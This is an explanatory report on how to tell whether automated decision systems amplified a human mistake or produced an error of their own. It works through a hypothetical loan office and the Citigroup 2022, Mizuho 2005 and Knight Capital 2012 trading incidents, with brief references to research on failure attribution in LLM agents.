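# When automated decision systems amplify human error and when they create errors of their own

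## How to tell an amplified error from one the machine created

An automated decision system is a computer program, or a group of programs, that makes decisions or carries out instructions with little or no human review of each case. Lenders use such systems to approve loans, brokers to place orders on stock exchanges, and software companies to change and run code. When one does harm, people often disagree about whether a person made a mistake that the machine carried out, faster and more often than anyone could by hand, or whether something went wrong inside the machine even though the people did their part correctly. The answer affects who should pay and what to repair, since a better check on what clerks type won't fix a program that mishandles correct entries.

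Both kinds of error occur in a decision pipeline, a chain of human and automated steps that turns information or an instruction into an action. In a loan office, for example, a manager sets the lending policy, a clerk types its figures into the software, and an applicant fills in a form. Programs then read the form, compare it with the policy, and send a letter. An amplified error is a human mistake that a machine carries out as specified, but faster, more often or more widely than a person could. An originated error enters at an automated step even though the human input to that step was sound.

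### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineering, the study of computing systems that people can justifiably trust, has exact terms for the steps in such a chain. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

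A fault that becomes active produces an error, and further computation turns that error into others. The system fails if an error reaches the interface where users receive its service. Many errors never reach it because the program overwrites the bad value, never uses it, or has a spare component that masks it. When a component fails, its failure acts as a fault on whatever depends on it, and the sequence repeats there.

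A fault can also sit in a system for years without effect until a particular input triggers it. In 2012, ordinary customer orders triggered such a fault in old code at the trading firm Knight Capital. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of fault dormant and reserve "latent" for undetected errors, but "latent fault" is also a common name for it. In "amplified error", the word "error" has its everyday meaning, which is broader than the engineering sense of an incorrect internal state.

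### Two tests

These terms describe how errors spread. To decide whether a person or a machine introduced an error, one has to ask what would have happened otherwise, and there are two ways to ask this.

The corrected-input test checks whether the pipeline would still have failed if the human input had been right. An investigator replaces the mistaken entry with the correct one, leaves the machine unchanged and traces the steps again. The manual-execution test checks whether a competent clerk carrying out the same instruction by hand, mistake included, would have made a smaller error of the same kind.

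Classifying a failure requires the results of both tests, because some failures happen only when a human mistake and a machine fault combine. In these joint errors, removing either one would have prevented the harm. The corrected-input test cannot distinguish joint errors from amplified ones, because a correct entry prevents both. A competent person working by hand avoids both joint and originated errors, so the manual-execution test cannot tell those two apart.

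| Still fails with the right human input? | Same kind of error by hand? | Class |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Amplified error |
| Yes | No | Originated error, or an interaction failure |
| No | No | Joint error |
| Yes | Yes | Two separate errors, each sufficient alone, or a mistaken instruction further up the chain |

### A loan office with the wrong threshold

Suppose a lender requires an income of at least €2,500 a month, and a clerk setting up the software types 3,500. The program refuses everyone whose income lies between the two figures. It processes 300 applications an hour, and 20 working hours pass before anyone notices. One applicant in five has an income in that range, and each wrongful refusal does €200 of harm, so the average harm is €40 per decision.

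If the clerk had typed 2,500 instead of 3,500, nothing would have gone wrong. A loan officer working from a memo with the figure 3,500 would have turned away the same kind of applicants, but fewer of them. The system therefore amplified the clerk's mistake. In engineers' terms, the slip is a configuration fault (a wrong parameter setting), the stored value 3,500 is the error, and the failure begins with the first refusal letter to a qualified applicant.

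The amplification factor is the harm done with automation divided by the harm that the same mistake would have done without it. Each of those harms is a product:

harm = decisions per hour × hours until noticed × average harm per decision

With the software, the harm is 300 × 20 × €40, or €240,000. Suppose a loan officer handles six applications an hour and discovers the mistake after ten hours because she meets the disappointed applicants in person. The manual harm is 6 × 10 × €40, or €2,400, so the software multiplies the harm by 100. It works 50 times as fast, and its mistake takes twice as long to discover. The harm per decision is the same in both cases.

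The amplification factor depends on the manual baseline, so the two should be reported together. A lender with no software and the same volume of business would need fifty officers, all working from the same faulty memo. If they too took ten hours to notice the mistake, they would do €120,000 of harm, and the factor would fall to 2. If one of them spotted it within the first hour, the harm would be €12,000 and the factor 20.

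### The same office with a faulty program

The program can also go wrong even when the clerk types the right threshold. Suppose the application form has one box for the amount of income and another for the currency, but the program reads only the amount. For years every applicant earns euros, so the fault has no effect. Then people with salaries in yen begin to apply. A monthly salary of 300,000 yen is worth €2,000 at 150 yen to the euro, which is too low for a loan, but the program treats it as €300,000 and approves the application.

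Suppose one application in fifty gives a salary in yen, half of those salaries fall short of the threshold once converted, and each bad loan loses €4,000. The average harm is again €40 per decision. Over 20 hours the program makes 6,000 decisions, grants 60 bad loans and loses €240,000, the same amount the mistyped threshold cost. But this error is originated, because there is no human entry to correct and an officer who saw "JPY" on the form would have converted the sum.

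The amplification factor isn't useful for a rule that gets every yen salary wrong, because the manual harm in the denominator is close to zero. A tired officer might misread one form in a thousand, and dividing by that small loss would give an enormous number, but it would be comparing an occasional lapse with an error the rule makes every time. The manual-execution test therefore depends on a judgment about whether two mistakes are of the same kind.

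A small change to the story makes the error a joint one. The clerk enters the threshold as "2.500", with a full stop to mark the thousands, although the office's instructions call for digits alone. The program interprets this as two and a half euros and approves almost everybody. A correct entry would have prevented the error, and so would having a colleague apply the threshold by hand, because they would have read it as two thousand five hundred.

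The line between joint and amplified errors is less firm than this example suggests. Avižienis and colleagues hold that a fault from outside a system can cause an error only if the system already has a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets the outside one do harm. On a strict reading, every amplified error is then a joint one, since the clerk's 3,500 did damage only because the software didn't check it against the written policy. But that reading counts a missing check as a fault, and designers sometimes leave protections out on purpose, to save money or to make a system easier to use. The manual-execution test gives a workable rule. The 3,500 error stays amplified because most loan officers would obey a memo with that figure. Most would question a memo that said 35,000, so if a program accepts that figure without a warning, the error is joint.

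### When every component works

Some failures can't be traced to a faulty step, even with these tests. Suppose the loan office converts weekly pay into monthly pay by multiplying by 52 and dividing by 12. It then buys a fraud screen from another supplier, which multiplies weekly pay by four and rejects any application whose monthly income exceeds that estimate by more than 5 percent. The office's figure is always 8.3 percent higher than the screen's, so the office rejects every applicant who is paid weekly, even though both programs meet their specifications.

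This is an interaction failure, in which each component does what it was built to do but the combination produces an error. By the two tests it counts as an originated error, since the human input was sound and a single clerk would have used one conversion throughout. But the error can't be traced to any one automated step, and testing each program against its own specification would never reveal it. In the lecture notes *Software System Safety*, Leveson (2004) distinguishes component failure accidents from system accidents, in which no component may have failed. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) judges that losses from interactions among properly working components are growing in number and importance. Leveson attributes this to software, which lets engineers build more complex systems with more tightly coupled parts, so that designers and operators can foresee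 fewer of the possible interactions.

### Related measures in research on AI agents

Researchers who study LLM agents use similar ideas, sometimes under the same names. An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and calling software tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines two "error amplification factors". The task-level factor, about 1.1 to 1.3, is the error rate of a team of agents divided by that of a single agent. The trace-level factor, about 4 to 17, estimates the extra computation that coordination failures cause.

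*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses the phrase for the probability that a group's combined output fails divided by the probability that one agent fails. For *n* independent agents whose work nobody checks, this ratio is at most *n*. Five agents that each err one time in ten produce at least one error 41 percent of the time, which is 4.1 times the rate for one agent. The paper also cites factors of 17.2 and 4.4, but these match the trace-level measure of extra work in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, so they are not failure probabilities. None of these quantities has a human baseline, and they can't replace the loan office's factor of 100.

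*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a test similar to the corrected-input test. It calls a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn a failed run into a successful one. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the decisive one. In a joint error, that rule would always select the person's mistake if the person's step came first. The definition is also hard to apply. Three experts who labelled failed runs marked between 15 and 30 percent of their own judgments as uncertain.

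Later work tries to separate the source of an error from the steps that pass it on. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a program that assesses whether a minimal repair to a step would have prevented the failure. If several repairs would have, the program applies fixed principles to distinguish the step that introduced the error from steps that "merely execute, propagate, or expose it". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) labels a fault "specification" if the agent's instructions were defective from the start and the agent could not have known, and "decision" if the agent had adequate information and still chose wrongly. Much like the manual-execution test, the condition about what the agent could have known excuses a machine only for mistakes that a careful reader of the instructions would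 also have carried out.

### Where the human input ends

People build every machine, write or commission its software and decide where to use it. One could therefore object that every machine error is really a human error, and that machines create none of their own. Leveson makes a similar argument from engineering. Software causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in circumstances where that behavior is unsafe, not by wearing out or breaking as a valve does. Leveson traces most losses that involve software to mistaken or incomplete requirements, which people write.

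Engineers encountered this regress long ago. If a program fails because a programmer made a mistake, one can still ask why the programmer made it. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell write in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* that "Fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion", and that the cause one names will vary with one's viewpoint. A repair shop can stop at the defective chip, while a semiconductor physicist will want to know why the chip failed. Rasmussen similarly argues in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that accident investigators can identify causes only by using a pragmatic rule for when to stop looking.

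For a decision pipeline, the stopping rule is the pipeline boundary, a stated line between human acts that count as input and those that count as part of the system. The yen salaries show how much the classification of an error depends on this boundary.

If the input includes only what clerks and applicants enter when they use the system, then all of it was correct, and the error counts as one the machine created.

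If we draw the line at deployment, the input also includes the branch manager's decision to install the program. Suppose the supplier's manual warned that the program handled only euros, and the manager did not read it. If the manager had heeded the warning, the office would have made no bad loans. But a human assistant hired just as carelessly would not have mistaken yen for euros. The error is joint because it required both the manager's oversight and the program's fault.

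If we draw the boundary between human input and the machine's work at the design stage, the programmer's code also counts as human input. One line of that code is in effect an instruction to take the number and ignore the currency. A person following that instruction by hand would have approved the same loans more slowly, so the error counts as amplified.

If we draw the line at design and count all code as human input, the objection is very nearly right. It fails for purely physical faults, such as a cosmic ray that corrupts a circuit, which Avižienis and colleagues list as natural faults with no human involvement. It is also hard to apply to programs that learn their rules from data, because no one wrote an instruction that a person could carry out by hand. Elsewhere it holds, but it puts a clerk's typing slip and a programmer's bug in the same class, which doesn't help a lender decide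 whether to retrain the clerks or rewrite the program. Drawing the line at use separates the two errors.

Whether an error counts as amplified or machine-created can depend on where the boundary is drawn, so each party to a dispute has a reason to prefer a particular boundary. The lender will want it drawn at use, where only the supplier's program is at fault, and the supplier will want it drawn at deployment, where the manager shares the blame. Whoever classifies the error has to set the boundary openly before reaching a verdict.

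Published classifications of AI risk make the same choice, though not always openly. *Astra* (2026) sorts risks by whether they begin in development, deployment or usage, and by whether the AI system or the end user is responsible. It attributes malfunctions caused by poor localization to the AI system, although people did the localizing. In effect, it draws the boundary between human and machine error at the point of use. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which catalogues risks described in other documents, attributes 38 percent of them to humans, 42 percent to AI and the remaining 20 percent to neither. These shares depend on how the source documents present risks, and would have been different if the boundary had been drawn elsewhere.

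### Where automation moves human error

The widest boundary includes the system's designers, who are central to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and wants to eliminate them. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also can't automate everything, so operators are left with whatever tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and operators can still make errors in them.

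Much of that new job is monitoring, which people do badly. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An automatic alarm can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Keeping a log does not solve the problem, because operators can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge calls the monitor's task "impossible" if the computer got the work because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, since no person can then check its decisions as it makes them.

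Taking over from the machine is also hard, because operators' skills fade without practice and they have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong and they need more skill than normal. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to recover the process.

Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, draws on later accidents to argue that these problems persist. Leveson likewise describes operators who now mostly supervise automation and make mistakes because they are confused about the system's state. It is harder to say how much human error moves in this way. Bainbridge gave no figures for designers' errors, explaining that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish, partly because the origin of an error could be disputed. Even if automation reduces the total number of errors, this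 argument is a reason not to assume that taking a person out of a task takes human error out of the result.

In the loan office, the difficulty of monitoring shows in how many hours pass before someone notices an error. At 300 decisions an hour, a supervisor has twelve seconds for each application, where a loan officer had ten minutes. Even a supervisor without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, could do little more than watch the overall approval rate. The mistyped threshold would lower that rate by twenty percentage points, while the currency fault, which costs the same, would raise it by one.

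## Two mistyped orders: Citigroup in 2022 and Mizuho in 2005

Traders call a slip at the keyboard a fat-finger error. In London in 2022 and in Tokyo in 2005, a trader put a number in the wrong box and an automated system began selling far more shares than anyone intended. The London system mostly carried out the trader's mistake. In Tokyo, a software fault then kept the broker from withdrawing its order, and Japanese courts had to decide who should pay for the losses.

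### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, Citigroup's London broker received a request to sell futures on a global share index. To offset part of the risk, a trader set out to sell $58 million of continental European shares. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in British markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of large financial firms, each reconstructed what happened in a *Final Notice* (2024).

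The order-entry program had one box for the dollar value of a basket of shares and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the program built a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

The trader then looked at a field that normally showed the basket's value. Because its price feed was down, the program used −1 in place of the missing price, so the field read −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued with the order. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

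A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five concerned hard blocks, which are limits a trader cannot override, and the rest concerned soft blocks, which a trader can override. The warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because price data was missing. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. A final window showed the value remaining after the hard blocks, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

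The orders went to an algorithm that sells in small slices over the day, following the usual pattern of trading volume. It started selling at 08:56:40. Within five minutes an index of European shares had fallen to just over 4 percent below its previous close. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check a colleague's booking, expecting a position of plus $1.075 billion, and saw a negative position of $800 million that was still growing. Cancelling the order took several attempts, and the selling stopped at 09:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the incident cost Citigroup $48 million.

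Nobody else at the firm had traced the fall to the order. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. As prices fell, the desk's staff phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. A second team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

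The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The fines were for breaching British rules that require trading firms to have effective controls. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013. The limit was $4 billion in 2022 and would have cancelled the whole order, but the firm had never introduced it in London.

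### What each control let through

The FCA published the value of the orders at each stage, so readers can calculate how much of the mistaken basket got past each layer.

| Layer | Value reaching it | Value left | Share let through | Share of original basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks at order entry | $444bn | $196bn | 44% | 44% |
| Soft warnings, overridden | $196bn | $196bn | 100% | 44% |
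| Final confirmation window | $196bn | $196bn | 100% | 44% |
| Acceptance by the trading system | $196bn | $189bn | 96% | 43% |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $189bn | $24.6bn | 13% | 5.5% |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $189bn | $1.4bn | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The last two rows start from $189 billion because the suspensions took effect only after selling had begun. The algorithm had sold part of 283 of the 284 orders by the time the trader cancelled.

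The hard blocks checked the order for each company's shares separately and stopped any above $2 billion or 200 million shares, so much of a mistake spread over 349 companies could pass. The trading system rejected seven more orders because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday. One of the automatic suspensions was less effective than it could have been because it halted trading in a share only after the price had moved 15 percent. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, and had not reviewed it since.

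The loss was limited to $48 million largely because the algorithm sold slowly, which gave the trader fourteen minutes to notice the mistake. The slow pace was meant to avoid pushing prices down, not to serve as a safety control. A method designed to sell at once would probably have sold many times as much.

### How close this comes to pure amplification

Under the corrected-input test, the trader would have typed 58 million into the other box, Citigroup would have sold $58 million of shares, and the broken price feed would have done no harm.

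By the manual-execution test, the algorithm clearly did not create the error, because a human dealer working through the same list of sell orders would also have sold too many shares, only more slowly. The FCA found that the algorithm "performed as CGML expected" (CGML is Citigroup's London firm). The algorithm sold about $1.7 million a second on average, a rate at which it would have finished the intended $58 million order in 34 seconds. The slip, not the automation, turned that order into one for $444 billion by multiplying it by the price of an index unit.

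The answer is less clear for the rest of the pipeline. Most dealers would have questioned an instruction to sell $444 billion of shares. In the loan office, the error was joint if the program accepted an absurd figure without a warning. Citigroup's program gave 711 warnings, but it is doubtful whether they should count. After a smaller incident in 2020, a trader on the same desk said that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. The firm's auditors found that year that nobody checked whether traders had good reason to override it.

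The −1 was a machine fault, and it hid the mistake in the one field the trader checked. The correct value would probably have stopped the trader, and if so, the error was joint. But the same trader soon afterwards clicked "OK" on a window showing $196 billion. The Citigroup trade is therefore best described as a human error that the system amplified and a machine fault made harder to catch.

A year earlier, Citigroup's system had produced an error without anyone mistyping an order. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, engineers had switched off some duplicate checks in January 2021, and a software bug also disabled the control against repeated orders. In May, the system turned one client's order into 1,066,493 orders, at about 600 a second, before staff stopped it. If human error means only mistakes made in using a system, this error originated in the machine.

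### Mizuho's order for shares that did not exist

The recruitment company J-Com listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange on 8 December 2005. A client of the broker Mizuho Securities wanted to sell one share at ¥610,000. At 9:27:56 an employee entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at ¥1, 42 times as many shares as J-Com had issued. The terminal displayed the warning "Beyond price limit", and the employee pressed Enter twice to dismiss it. *Haftung der Börse für eine fehlerhaft unterlassene Handelsunterbrechung im Falle eines Mistrade* (Sumida, 2014) recounts the Tokyo High Court's findings about the minutes that followed.

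A colleague noticed almost at once and sent a cancellation at 9:29:21. Mizuho had sold 1,822 shares by then. The exchange's system returned a message that the order was already complete, but kept filling it. Five more attempts to cancel the order and three to amend it also failed. By 9:31:29 Mizuho had sold more shares than existed, and by 9:33:25 it had sold 43,535, three times the number issued. At 9:35:43 its staff began buying up the rest of their own order, and they finished at 9:37:17. Eight seconds later the exchange telephoned to say it had decided to halt trading.

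The fault that blocked the cancellation had been dormant for more than five years. A seminar paper on the appeal, *みずほ証券対東証控訴審* (十亀, 2013), lists seven conditions that had to coincide to trigger it. Among them, the share had to be newly listed and without a first price, and the order had to be priced outside the permitted range and large enough to reverse the balance between buyers and sellers. If someone then tried to cancel while matching buy orders were waiting, the program mistook a partly filled order for a completely filled one and stopped before looking for it. An ordinary order would not have triggered the fault, but the typing error helped to do so by giving the order the necessary size and price.

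Judging by Mizuho's own figures, the slip alone would have cost it about ¥0.3 billion, less than 1 percent of its total loss. InvestmentNews' *$121M award for botched transaction rocks Tokyo exchange* (2009) gives the total as ¥40.7 billion, and *Mizuho seeks $350 million from TSE* reports that Mizuho asked the exchange for ¥40.4 billion for the sales it had been unable to cancel. The ¥0.3 billion is a difference between two rounded numbers, but it is plausible. Mizuho paid ¥912,000 a share to settle with buyers, according to Euromoney's *Japan: TSE sued over Mizuho keystroke blunder*, and the first sale was at ¥672,000. At those prices, the loss on 1,822 shares is about ¥0.4 billion.

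In this report's terms, the order therefore involved two errors. The loss up to 9:29:21 was an amplified error, which a working cancellation would not have undone. Nearly all the rest was a joint error, because either a correct order or a working cancellation would have prevented it. The failed cancellation and the slow response to it made the loss roughly a hundred times larger. That figure is not an amplification factor, because it compares the loss with what would have happened on a working computer system, not with trading by hand.

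### How the courts divided the loss

Mizuho sued the exchange for about ¥41.5 billion, including legal fees. The Tokyo District Court in December 2009 and the Tokyo High Court in July 2013 both ordered the exchange to pay about ¥10.7 billion, though their reasoning differed somewhat.

The High Court held that the exchange owed its members a system that could cancel orders, and that it had failed to provide one. But the exchange's rules, which Mizuho had accepted, excluded liability except for intent or gross negligence. The court would find gross negligence only if the harm had been easy to foresee and easy to avoid. According to Matsushima (松島, 2013), in *みずほ証券株式会社 vs株式会社東京証券取引所（株の誤発注事件の控訴審）*, a lawyer's digest of the ruling, the two sides' experts disagreed about whether the bug had been easy to find. The judges thought it important to avoid hindsight and noted that the bug had not shown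 itself in five years. They concluded that Mizuho had not proved gross negligence, so the exchange owed nothing for the bug itself.

The court held that an exchange has a duty to halt trading when trading is plainly abnormal. Once Mizuho had sold three times as many shares as existed, the exchange's officials should have seen that buyers could not all receive their shares. The court allowed them about a minute to act, and found that they could have stopped trading by 9:35 and were grossly negligent in not doing so. The exchange was therefore liable only for the loss on sales after that time, which came to ¥15,017,326,441.

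The court then took 30 percent off for Mizuho's own carelessness. It cited the typing mistake, the dismissed warning, the lack of any limit tied to the number of shares issued, and the lack of a second person to check an order that had set off a warning. Mizuho had objected that the correct order would have set off the same warning, because ¥610,000 was also outside the permitted band, but the judges still counted dismissing it against the firm. The remaining 70 percent was ¥10,512,128,508. The final award was ¥200 million higher, probably to cover lawyers' fees.

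The 30-to-70 split applied to little more than a third of the claim. Mizuho also bore all of the loss from before 9:35, so the exchange paid about 26 percent of the total and Mizuho bore about 74 percent. In setting the split, the High Court compared the broker's carelessness with the slowness of exchange officials, both human failings, and gave the bug no weight of its own. The District Court had come closer to weighing the software's part. It treated the software and the staff's response as parts of one "market system" and judged the exchange's fault more serious than Mizuho's, partly because that system was defective (ruling quoted in Senzu, 2013, *証券取引所が取引参加者に対して負う責任*).

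Legal scholars disagree about the 30 percent. Yanaga, a professor at the University of Tsukuba, compares Mizuho to a patient whom a hospital treats negligently for a self-inflicted injury (*システム開発・運用と重過失*, 弥永, 2013). In that case, no one would reduce the hospital's liability on the ground that the patient caused the original injury. Senzu compares Mizuho to a householder who starts a fire through gross negligence and then complains that the firefighters were slow, and would have assigned Mizuho the larger share.

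The corrected-input test can't settle this disagreement, because either avoiding the slip or halting promptly would have prevented the entire loss after 9:35. Any division into percentages has to come from a judgment about fairness, which is how the High Court described its own division.

The choice of 9:35 affected the award more than the percentages did. If the court had accepted Yanaga's argument and dropped the reduction, the exchange would have owed about ¥4.5 billion more. If it had kept the 70 percent but started from 9:29:21, when Mizuho first tried to cancel, the award would have been around ¥29 billion. Mizuho argued for that time, among others. Sumida considers the court's reasons for choosing 9:35 unclear.

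## Knight Capital, 2012: correct orders, old code and 45 minutes of trading

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million while filling 212 customer orders. Its order-routing program bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares that no customer had asked for, and Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop it. The customer orders contained no mistake, unlike those at Citigroup and Mizuho, where someone had typed a number into the wrong box.

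Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest description of its accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### The router and its unused code

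The router, called SMARS, received customers' orders, known as parent orders, from other parts of Knight's trading platform. It split each one into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges and other venues where shares were available. A parent order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 shares each. A router like this has to count the shares its child orders have bought so that it stops at 1,000.

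One function of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares that its child orders had traded and stopped sending more when the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other software could still call it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps so that another application could use it, which disabled the count inside Power Peg. Nobody retested Power Peg, and because nobody used it, the fault had no effect for seven years.

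In July 2012 the SEC approved the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, a new way of trading small investors' orders that was due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. The code was to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting that determines which code the router runs. A "yes" that had once turned on Power Peg would now turn on the retail program code. Reusing the flag was safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from every server.

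The router ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had the old code. An order with the flag set to "yes" would now go through the retail program on seven servers and through Power Peg on the eighth.

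Programmers often leave unused code in place because deleting it takes work and may break something else. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, cites Knight's router as evidence that the problem long predates them.

### The morning of 1 August

The first signs appeared at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. As the router processed orders that some customers had sent for early trading, another Knight system began sending automatic e-mails to a group of staff. The e-mails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

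When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the retail orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which rapidly sent out child orders and had no working count to stop it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this information to the router.

Senior staff saw within moments of the opening that a large position was building up in what Knight called the 33 Account. This account temporarily held positions from several sources, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order, so nobody could quickly tell where the new positions came from. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

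Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the problem while the router went on trading. They uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it, although it was working correctly there. Undoing the latest change is a common first response when software misbehaves, and this change was only days old. Removing the new code left those servers with Power Peg, so further customer orders set off the same runaway trading there. The SEC does not say when this happened or estimate how much of the loss resulted from it.

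The new code worked wherever Knight installed it. The runaway orders came first from the server where it was missing, and then from the other servers after Knight removed it from them. Yet Knight also pointed to the new software in its first public explanation, as Popper reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012).

### How large the error grew

The router had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares, by the time Knight stopped it. That is about 18,900 trades for each of the 212 customer orders, at roughly 100 shares a trade. The SEC (2013) called these trades "orders" in its press release on the settlement, but the settlement itself refers to executions, or completed trades. Knight's market-making business averaged about 2.5 million US share trades a day that quarter (Knight Capital Group, 2012), so the router made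 1.6 times an average day's trades in 45 minutes.

Trading on this scale moved prices against Knight. In 37 of the stocks, the price changed by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. According to Popper, the firm's buying drove up many share prices, and it apparently lost its money when it had to sell the overvalued shares at lower prices. Advanced Trading reports that Knight reduced its initial position of around $7 billion to $4.6 billion by the end of the day.

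Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million. It later reported $457.6 million in trading losses, or $461.1 million with related costs. The loss averages about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes of trading, but part of it became final only when Knight sold off its unwanted positions after the router had stopped.

The speed at which the positions grew is more useful for judging Knight's controls. At the end, Knight was $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks, meaning that it owned shares it did not want, and $3.15 billion short in the other 74, meaning that it had sold shares it did not have and would need to buy. Together these come to $6.65 billion:

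$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the gross position in the 33 Account. At its average rate, the router would have reached that limit in about eight-tenths of a second, and even starting at a tenth of that rate, it would have taken only eight seconds. Knight lost about seven cents per dollar of its final position. At the same loss per dollar, a $2 million position would have cost it around $140,000.

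Knight had set a position limit for the account but had not linked the account to any control that could block orders, and the router kept trading until the position was more than 3,000 times the limit. The firm knew how to build an automatic stop, since certain strategies of a single trading group shut down when their losses passed a set amount. Similarly, ten years later, Citigroup had a hard limit in New York that it had never introduced in London.

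Limits of this kind are still far from universal. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems that let large language models trade options. Only 10 of the 22 able to place orders fully enforced a limit before each trade, and 17 of the 26 could trade without any mandatory human step.

### Where the error began

Knight's accident changes class each time the pipeline boundary moves.

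| Human acts that count as input | Still fails with the right input? | Same kind of error by hand? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customers' orders | Yes | No | Originated error |
| Also the installation in July 2012 | No | No | Joint error |
| Also the design choices of 2003, 2005 and 2012 | No | Yes, if the person obeyed the code to the letter | Amplified error |

If only the customers' orders count as human input, that input was correct and the pipeline failed anyway. A dealer given the same 212 orders would have bought or sold the shares and stopped. By this definition, Knight is about as clear a case of an originated error as the loan program that treated yen as euros.

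With the boundary at deployment, the technician's work is part of the input, and correcting it would have prevented the accident. The manual-execution test replaces the eight servers with eight dealers. Seven receive a memo describing the new procedure for retail orders, but the eighth does not and follows the old one. This dealer would handle some orders by the wrong method, but the old procedure included a count, and even a dealer who had lost the tally sheet would not buy a customer's 1,000 shares thousands of times over. The error is joint because the missed server did serious harm only because Power Peg's count no longer worked, and the broken count had been harmless as long as nothing called Power Peg.

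The widest boundary includes the choices people at Knight made when designing and maintaining the router: leaving Power Peg on the servers, moving the counting function without a retest, and giving an old flag a new meaning. At this boundary, the code counts as a human instruction to send child orders without checking how many shares they had traded. A clerk who followed that instruction would also have traded too much. At six orders a minute for 100 shares each, the clerk would have traded 27,000 shares in 45 minutes, and the router traded about 15,000 times as many.

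However, the word "amplified" fits less well here than it did for the mistyped loan threshold. The loan clerk typed the wrong figure, but nobody at Knight wrote a rule to trade without limit. That rule was a side effect of moving a piece of code. Most people would also have questioned it, which again suggests a joint error. It is safer to say that in this borderline case every cause was a human act, and that the machine still lacked a check that almost any person would have supplied.

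Part of the accident also resembles an interaction failure, because the old code interpreted a "yes" flag differently from the software that sent it. The disabled count, however, was an ordinary fault in one component, and testing Power Peg alone could have revealed it.

The analysis could also include the stock exchange and its regulator. *In Knight Capital fiasco a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) counted 35 changes to the New York Stock Exchange's trading rules that year. Most were minor, but they obliged firms to keep updating their systems. The exchange issued three on the day of the accident, and the Retail Liquidity Program began less than a month after its approval. Haste cannot explain the fault that dated from 2005. It might help explain why a technician overlooked a server, but neither Gandel nor the SEC shows that it did.

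The SEC wrote of the accident that automated trading "amplifies certain risks" and that without proper controls its speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The SEC was describing how large an error can become, whether a trader or a program made it. The boundary and the two tests concern where the error entered, so the error at Knight still counts as originated. Knight's system produced an error that no customer had made, and its speed then enlarged it.

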